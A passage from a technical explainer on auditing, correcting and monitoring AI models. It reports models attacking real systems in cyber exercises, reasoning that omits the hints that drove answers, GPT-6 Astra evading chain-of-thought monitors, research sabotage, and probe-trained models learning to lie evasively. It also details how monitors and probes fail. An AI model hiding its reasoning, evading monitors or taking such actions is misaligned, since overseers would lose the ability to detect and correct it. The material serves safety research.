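| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It engaged the target in 23% of runs |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It stopped in every run, compared with 5.5% before |

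These results point to different failure modes, though a team that had read only the list of harmful actions could easily have treated them as the same problem. Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was a real company and seems to have assumed that it had permission. Its behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission, but not evidence about whether the target was real. Mythos 5 continued even when it acknowledged that the systems might be real, and stopped only when the evidence was conclusive.

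### What the internal evidence showed

Anthropic also examined the models' activations to see whether their text matched their internal representations. One tool measured how closely an activation resembled those that normally come before a given word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, it did not write words such as "probably" or "perhaps", but activations associated with those words appeared at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in similar passages.

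The natural language autoencoders described earlier, which turn activations into text, gave a similar hint. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that it was real, so the model may have had doubts it did not express. However, these autoencoders can invent things, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would give the same signal in an environment that really was simulated.

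The researchers also looked for signs that the models were making excuses. They found a stable signal of this in 4% of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions, where the tool produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But Mythos 5 was writing out an argument for continuing at the time, so the phrase could be an accurate summary of the text. For the internal research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said that it would not attack a real target and then carried on. They found no reliable signal in answers where it stopped. That comparison would be more persuasive with many such answers, because a signal with the same frequency would be absent from a group of 15 about half the time.

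Anthropic calls the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive, which seems right. It is consistent with the other findings but could not have established them. The edited transcripts are better evidence about causes, because they show what changed the model's behaviour without anyone having to interpret its thoughts. But each run starts from a history of harmful actions, which may itself encourage the model to continue. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when researchers reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before an action, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

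None of this settles whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Its answers contradicted each other, and they acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the model was told the question was private. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

The researchers did not find a single root cause in training either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had proposed that flawed training tasks, which a model can complete only or more easily by cheating, were partly responsible. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did so. Flawed tasks can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that they produced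 it in Mythos 5. The milder biased reasoning that researchers found in that model's training did not become more common as training went on.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted limits. STPA might have led someone to this case, since it involves looking for conditions that make a normally safe action unsafe, and attacking a target in these exercises is safe only while the target is fictional. In a later simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke the behaviour.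 The models were also right whenever they concluded that the surroundings were fake. Anthropic now includes the scenario in its standard tests before release.

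## Correcting how a system decides

A team that knows a model relies on the wrong thing can change the training data, penalise that reliance during training, or alter the finished model's activations or weights. The obvious baseline for all of these methods is plain retraining on corrected data.

### Changing the data

Plain retraining works if the shortcut doesn't predict the right answer in the new data. A classifier that trains on wolves in meadows and huskies in snow gains nothing by treating snow as a sign of a wolf. Deleting the shortcut can also work. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the header words from their newsgroup messages, the classifier became more accurate on websites.

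Often the right data don't exist. The forecasting model issues false warnings in spring because almost every weapons test in its archive took place then. The developers can't add records of autumn tests, because those tests never happened. They could delete the dates, but snow cover in the satellite pictures would still reveal the season.

Deleting a column of data can also remove information that matters. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model meant to help hospitals prioritise pneumonia patients. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, because hospitals had given them better care. Asthma raises the risk, so a model without the asthma column would still underestimate the danger to these patients, though less badly.

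### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues keep the data and change what training rewards. Someone marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, and the software minimises

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)/∂*x*ₙᵢ)² + *λ*₂ Σⱼ *θ*ⱼ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct class for example *n* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. The last term keeps the weights *θ* small. In the middle term, *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if someone has marked input *i* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that input would change the network's log probabilities. The middle term therefore penalizes the network for being sensitive to marked inputs, and *λ*₁ controls the strength of that penalty.

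To test this, the researchers put a grey square in a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did as well as it does on digits without squares, about 96%.

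Plain retraining on clean images would have achieved the same result, so the penalty is useful mainly when clean images are hard to get. It may require only a few marked images. In a simpler test with tiny coloured images, marking about 1,000 of them, or 5% of the training set, made the network switch to a different rule, and marking 50 was enough if every training batch included marked examples.

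*λ*₁ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data. Held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so accuracy would be highest with no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If it is much too large, the penalty outweighs the answers in training and the network does no better than guessing.

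The penalty can only shrink an influence, so it would push the effect of asthma towards zero, but that effect needs to be reversed. The penalty also acts only on the gradient at the training examples, and that gradient can be zero even when the network relies on the square. A team should therefore change the square after training and check that the answer stays the same.

If nobody knows which inputs to mark, the software can train one network, mark the inputs it was most sensitive to, train a second network not to rely on them, and so on. An expert then chooses the network that relies on the most sensible inputs. On the digits, the second network already recovered normal accuracy, but some later ones used the squares again.

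### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marking inputs is harder when the shortcut is spread throughout a text. A biography can reveal someone's gender through a name, pronouns and many subtler word choices. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead removed this kind of shortcut inside the model.

In one experiment, researchers built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore score perfectly on them by detecting either profession or gender.

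The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into internal features and estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature to zero. This gave them 67 features that mattered. They read the passages in which each was most active, looked at the words it promoted, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. One, for example, promoted language associated with women. They then switched off all 55. If a feature has strength *z* and its pattern of activations is *v*, switching it off changes the activations *h* to

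*h*′ = *h* − *zv*

They call the procedure SHIFT. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with the features still off.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If "professor" predictions are counted as "man" and "nurse" predictions as "woman", a classifier that ignores gender should match the gender label about 50% of the time.

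| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons switched off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features switched off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
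| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also show how accurate the original classifier was for each group. It was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% for female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to about 92% and 84%, and retraining raised them to 95% and 91%.

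The last row of the table shows plain retraining on balanced biographies. SHIFT followed by retraining matches it overall but is three points worse in the worst group, so a team should use SHIFT only if it can't get balanced biographies. SHIFT did better than concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography only by how closely the model's representation of it resembles a list of named concepts. The researchers could not run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them in this model.

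The experiment was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew it was gender. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and SHIFT would not remove a shortcut in that portion. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a later method that matches or slightly beats SHIFT on the same task with fewer features and less computing time.

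### Steering

Switching off a feature removes only as much of it as is present. Steering adds the same push to every input:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is a direction in the model's activations and *α* sets how strongly it is applied. Barez and colleagues show how to find *v* using the example of a medical chatbot that drops its advice as soon as a patient objects. Developers write pairs of texts, one expressing the behaviour they want ("I maintain my assessment") and one expressing the opposite. They record the activations for each text at a chosen layer, then subtract the average for the opposite behaviour from the average for the wanted behaviour. The difference is *v*. The software adds it, scaled by *α*, to the activations at that layer each time the chatbot generates a token.

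Steering takes little compute, leaves the model's weights unchanged and is easy to turn off. But its effect doesn't depend on whether the user is right. If developers steer a chatbot to insist that a patient who fainted should see a doctor, it may also resist when the patient correctly points out a mistake. Retraining it on examples of both situations could teach it when to insist and when to accept a correction.

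Barez and colleagues report that steering often works less well on tasks that differ somewhat from the examples used to find *v*, and nothing alerts the operator when it stops working. They also note that an instruction in the prompt often works better than more invasive methods, so developers should try that first.

It is easy to steer the wrong feature when choosing it by its label. In May 2026 Anthropic described two features that both seemed to represent the colour green and were active when its researchers asked a model the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the second did not change the answer, because that feature fed into features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature made the model give the code for blue.

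The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to affect it. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5. When it saw only the passages that most activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. When it also saw the later features that each one feeds into, its score improved to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. SHIFT partly avoids this problem because researchers estimate a feature's effect on the output before anyone reads its label.

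### Editing the weights

Weight editing changes the model permanently. One well-known method, ROME, treats a matrix of weights *W* in one layer as a lookup table. A pattern of activations *k* that represents "Paris" goes in, and a pattern *Wk* that carries facts about Paris comes out. The simplest edit that makes a new pattern *v*\* come out instead is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k*)

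Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*\*, but any other pattern *q* receives a share (*k*·*q*)/(*k*·*k*) of the same change. If this share is 0.3 for "Marseille", 30% of the edit to Paris also applies to Marseille. ROME reduces this spillover by using statistics on how the model represents other subjects.

Even so, Barez and colleagues report that ROME and other early methods substantially damaged models' general abilities. Newer methods, such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, do much less damage. Editing a model to correct one outdated fact takes far less computation than retraining it, but editing is less suited to a shortcut like gender, which affects the output through dozens of features. Barez and colleagues also sketch how ROME could remove a backdoor that reveals a password, but the developers in their example already know the trigger, which the TrojAI teams usually had to find first.

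### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME chooses which layer to edit by first locating where the model stores facts. Surprisingly, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that locating facts doesn't help with this choice.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They located each fact with a method called causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of the prompt, which made the model much less likely to give the right answer, then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Separately, they used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and measured how well each edit worked.

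The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there.

Average edit success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to predict, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

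They suggest that a model builds up information about a fact over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested only simple facts in two fairly small models, and other kinds of behaviour may differ.

SHIFT also depends on locating something inside a model, and it worked, probably because Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting a feature to zero and then made that same change. Causal tracing, by contrast, measures the effect of restoring activations, while ROME changes weights. Tracing was most informative when the editing task closely resembled it, with the same noisy prompt and the same target answer. This suggests that a team should measure the effect of the change it plans to make.

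### Repairs that hide a behaviour

A model can stop showing a behaviour without losing the ability behind it. Barez and colleagues cite research that found safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. Later training on an unrelated task can bring the unwanted behaviour back by accident.

Editing a model's weights may remove unwanted knowledge more thoroughly. A method called PISCES finds the model's internal features for a topic, such as biological toxins, and reverses them in the weights that produce them. It reduced models' accuracy on the chosen topics to near chance while preserving their general abilities. Barez and colleagues warn that certain prompts may still retrieve some of the knowledge.

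The most durable fix that O'Brien and colleagues describe is also the most expensive. They filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. However, a model trained this way can still look the information up if it has a search tool.

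A team checking a repair should therefore try to undo it, for example by rephrasing the prompts or briefly training the model on something else. The team also has to repeat its earlier tests, even if the repair changed only the model's activations.

### Training against a probe

Developers can also use a model's activations as a training signal. For example, they can penalise the model whenever a probe detects lying. Many safety researchers think this is a terrible idea. Steven Byrnes quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the most forbidden technique", because the model will learn to hide its reasoning from the tools people need to catch it misbehaving.

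For example, suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 1, a lie that the probe misses earns 2, and a lie that it catches earns −1. If the probe catches 90% of lies, lying earns −0.7 on average, which is less than honesty earns. But if the model happens to try a kind of lie that the probe catches only 20% of the time, that kind earns 1.4 on average, and training will reinforce it. With these rewards, any kind of lie that the probe catches less than a third of the time earns more than honesty.

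Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found in 2025 that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or evasive. The research organisation FAR.AI explains in *Avoiding AI Deception* that models learn evasion more easily when the training method directly shows them that undetected lies are rewarded most. A standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model helped keep models honest. In the example above, this penalty would make it harder for the model to learn the unusual kinds of lie that the probe misses.

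In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small language model to give fewer toxic replies to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment, a scorer picked the least and most toxic, and training moved the model towards the least toxic reply and away from the most toxic one. The scorer was either a text classifier or one or more probes that read the model's activations. Afterwards, the researchers tested whether probes not used in training could still detect toxicity. The table gives the probes' AUC, the measure TrojAI used for its detectors.

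| Scorer | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | New probes trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. Surprisingly, training with the text classifier damaged the probes more than training with probes did. If this holds more generally, keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee they will still work afterwards. But the researchers ran the experiment only once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% could easily be chance.

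In their second experiment, the training software could calculate directly how to change the model's activations to lower the probe's score. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, which suggests some evasion, but new probes still worked well. Wehner and Fritz also cite a study by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade simple linear probes but not some more elaborate ones.

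In the most ambitious test, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma 3, a 12-billion-weight model, to correct or retract its own false statements. The full system, in which probes also monitor the model in use and prompt it to correct itself, produced 58% fewer false statements than the original model. Without the monitoring and prompts, the trained model produced only 10% fewer. The original model with the same monitoring produced roughly 31% fewer, so the training isn't needed for much of the benefit.

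To prevent evasion, Prasad and colleagues ran the training probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's corrections. Because the probes were not applied to the trained model's own activations, it could raise its score only by changing what it wrote. After training, the probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original. Scores on most standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the largest drop was two points. The researchers acknowledge that more training might still teach the model to evade the probes.

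Training with probes is cheaper than ordinary training. Over the first 300 steps, scoring with probes cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having a larger model check the facts by web search would have cost about $344,000.

Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that researchers should study how well using a model's internals in training works instead of treating it as taboo. Some goals, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching, may be much easier to specify with internals. Nanda also points out that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason why internals should be off limits when outputs are not.

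Nanda takes the risk seriously, however, and is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe while the model trains. A model that trains against one fixed probe may learn to avoid only that probe, in which case developers can train another afterwards. If they update the probe every 100 steps, the model may end up with activations that no probe can read.

Critics who replied to Nanda want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can still be used to test models. If developers train against a model's internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they may only have taught the model to hide it. One critic also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody proves that it causes hiding, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replies that interpretability isn't a single tool that either works or breaks, and that nobody yet has a lie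 detector reliable enough to use as a test.

Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models but thinks a different design might avoid the problem. If a system stored its beliefs separately from its desires, a probe could read the beliefs while the reward changed only the desires. Training would then not directly push the beliefs into a form the probe can't read. Byrnes concedes that such a system could still find, by chance, a deceptive plan that the probe misses, and would then learn to repeat it.

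The encouraging results so far are for toxicity and false statements. Researchers can check the text for these without a probe, so they would notice if the model had learned to evade the probe. Deception may not be detectable from the text alone, so researchers could fail to notice that the probe had stopped working.

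## Checking decisions while a system is in use

After deployment, a team no longer chooses the inputs and often doesn't know the right answers, but it can still check each decision as the system makes it. Some checks estimate how likely the system is to be wrong. Others search a model's text or activations for signs of harmful behaviour. Guards block unsafe actions, whatever caused them. Every check misses some failures and raises some false alarms, so a team needs to know both rates before it can treat the check's results as evidence.

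### Confidence scores

The check that needs the least computation uses the probability that a classifier already gives with its answer. If the probability falls below a threshold, software can send the input to a person or another model. The threshold is only meaningful if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% probability are right about 90% of the time.

Calibration error measures how far a model is from this ideal. A tester sorts the model's answers into groups by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

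calibration error = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total, *a*ₖ is the group's accuracy and *c*ₖ its average confidence. A hypothetical aircraft classifier might produce these results on 1,000 images:

| Average confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
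| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10, or 7 points. An operator who accepts only the top group's answers and trusts the stated confidence will expect 30 mistakes in 600 images but get 60.

This kind of overconfidence is common and fairly easy to reduce. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 17 points in a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. They reduced it to about one point by dividing the network's final scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If two labels have scores of 4 and 1, the usual conversion gives the first a probability of 95%, while a temperature of 2 lowers that to 82%. The order of the labels doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

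Developers choose the temperature using held-out data, and the correction may stop working when conditions change. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by making images progressively blurrier, noisier or otherwise more distorted. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, so confidence scores became less dependable in the conditions where an operator would most need a warning. Good calibration on ordinary images did not reliably carry over to distorted ones.

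Calibration is also hard to check when events are rare. If the weapons-test model has issued ten forecasts of 90% and nine came true, the underlying success rate of such forecasts could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. A well-calibrated model also isn't necessarily useful. If tests happen in 2% of weeks, a model that forecasts 2% every week is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the analyst tell one week from another.

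### Inputs outside the intended conditions

A classifier that has only aircraft labels must divide 100% confidence among them, even for a photograph of a ship. Its confidence in each label may be low, but this is not guaranteed. A separate check can test whether the input falls within the system's operational design domain.

Some of these conditions are easy to measure. If a team has validated a classifier only for daytime images from one type of camera, ordinary code can read the time and camera model attached to each image and reject any that don't match. This check is reliable but covers only the conditions the team listed.

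To catch other unfamiliar inputs, software can compare a network's activations with those it produced on the training data. A simple version calculates a distance

*d* = √(Σᵢ ((*h*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)/*s*ᵢ)²)

where *h*ᵢ is an activation for the new input, and *μ*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that activation in training. Suppose two activations average 5 and 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. An image that produces 8 and 4 is three standard deviations from the first average and four from the second, so *d* = 5. The team might set the alarm threshold at the distance that only 1% of familiar images exceed. (Fuller versions also take account of correlations between activations.)

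The check cannot detect differences that the network ignores. If a wolf classifier responds only to snow, a sheep in snow will produce almost the same activations as a wolf in snow, so the distance will be small even though the classifier will confidently label the sheep a wolf.

Checking the image itself avoids this dependence but can fail in other ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures of the kind they were trained on.

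A correct alarm is useful only if the rest of the system can respond to it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, says that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. When San Francisco's traffic signals failed, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the streets. The survey recommends a fallback chosen for the task, such as setting the load down before stopping. It also warns that monitoring gives little protection if the alarm comes too late or the operator lacks the authority to act.

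### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model, called a monitor, can read this chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. The monitor might output a score from 0 to 10 or a label such as "possible data theft". It can catch a plan before the model acts on it, but only if the plan appears in the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much a model's written reasoning reveals about how it reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint made a model change its answer to the suggested one, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.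 Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn full reward by following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

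These results count against treating a chain of thought as a faithful explanation. They are less damaging to monitoring, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They repeated earlier experiments but made the unwanted behaviour hard enough that the models had to reason in writing to carry it out, and a monitor could then detect it. On this view, safety depends on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what it reads. The text can leave out many influences on an answer as long as it includes the steps needed to do serious harm.

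Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal problems that its answer doesn't show. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview was given a task to continue after it had already begun to compromise some research. It continued to compromise the research in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, it was much more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that did not match its reasoning, a mismatch that a monitor reading only the outputs would have missed.

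### GPT-6 Astra and shorter reasoning

The argument for monitoring assumes that difficult tasks need written reasoning, but newer models can do more without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI compares monitors that read only the chain of thought, monitors that read only the model's actions and outputs, and full-context monitors that read both. It scores each with g-mean², the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it passes. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of cases at random scores 0.25.

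In some of the tests, as in the 2025 experiments, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps the model took, or whether the model cheated on a programming task. Averaged over the tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more reasoning, but at the same effort setting Astra usually wrote much less than Sol, and sometimes wrote none.

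Longer reasoning did not always help. On one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better on Astra than on Sol.

Two other measurements help explain the decline:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
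|---|---|---|
| Length of mathematics problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the first measurement, which expresses a problem's difficulty as the time a person needs to solve it. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. If the figure is roughly right, Astra can do about nine times as much work as Sol without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

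The second measurement comes from OpenAI and covers harmless instructions, such as using only lowercase letters. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.5 was 1.7%. A model that can change how it writes its reasoning when instructed, while still solving the problem, could also make that reasoning look innocent, so the written reasoning is weaker evidence. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors.

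Astra is still limited in what it can do unobserved. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output while it worked on a programming task. A full-context monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics always detected the work. For tasks that need long reasoning, this supports Emmons and colleagues' argument, but AISI's measurement suggests that fewer tasks now need it.

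OpenAI has not established why Astra is harder to monitor. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward particular kinds of reasoning text, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts the claim about architecture because Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes a model's activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token and so allows more calculation per token. Both sides accept that monitoring has become harder. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

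OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests showed that Astra respects security and safety restrictions more often than Sol does. OpenAI had each model redo the last step of 54,218 past programming tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. *Safety overview* (2026) also says that OpenAI's monitoring now covers every use in which Astra operates other software.

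The monitor may have flagged Astra less often than Sol because Astra behaved better or because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. Worse detection would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. That seems unlikely, because the monitor also reads the model's actions, and monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. But a smaller drop in detection could explain part of the difference.

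Outside organisations may see less of a system's reasoning than its developer does. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's service supplied summaries of Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Customers should measure how often such summaries arrive before relying on them as a safeguard.

Anthropic has started to supplement the text with evidence from inside its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of audits, and a judge model scored how far the model's internal states reflected awareness of a test. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked this awareness to a specific choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic does little to estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An assurance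 team needs that estimate to judge how far the audit results apply to ordinary use.

### Probes

A probe reads a model's activations directly, so it can detect something the model has not written down. To train one, developers collect labelled examples, such as 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and 1,000 ordinary requests. They run the model on each and record the activations *h* at a chosen layer. They then fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

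*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

is close to 1 for the attacks and close to 0 for the rest. In use, the probe calculates *p* for each new request and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations they use. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token. A probe on a layer with 8,000 activations adds 8,000 multiplications, less than a ten-millionth of the total. A separate monitoring model with 10 billion weights would add about 10%. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), Alex McKenzie and colleagues found that probes recognised high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, while using about a millionth of the computation.

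Long inputs are difficult for probes. Suppose a document has 50,000 tokens and only 100 of them concern an attack. If the probe scores each token from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, those 100 can raise the average by at most 0.002. If it uses the highest score instead, it will detect them, but any harmless token could also cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the probe would flag about 5% of harmless documents of this length.

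In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. Existing probes performed poorly when inputs went from short to long. New designs that pick out the strongest signals handled long inputs better, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns. Combining a probe with a language model that acts as a second classifier gave the best accuracy for the cost. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

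A probe can also learn a shortcut. If all the attack examples mention computers and few of the others do, the probe may detect the topic instead of the attack and raise an alarm on a student's programming homework. Developers can reduce this risk by including harmless requests about the same topics in the training data. They can also train an identical probe on random labels. If that probe does well on its training examples, it has memorised them. The original probe could have done the same, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

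A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use, like the month in the forecasting model, and Barez and colleagues urge care in interpreting such findings. This matters less for monitoring than for explanation, because an alarm can be useful whether or not the signal causes the behaviour. But a signal that only accompanied the behaviour in training can disappear under new conditions. Retraining the model may also change its activations, so the team must test the probe again afterwards.

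One of the strongest results for a probe comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a probe on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, but the researchers still considered it inadequate as a robust defence.

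### Most alarms can be false

Like the backdoor detectors, a monitor can be wrong about most of what it flags, because harmful uses are far rarer than harmless ones. Suppose one use in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful uses and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million uses, the results will average:

| | Uses | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

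Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general, if *r* is the share of uses that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

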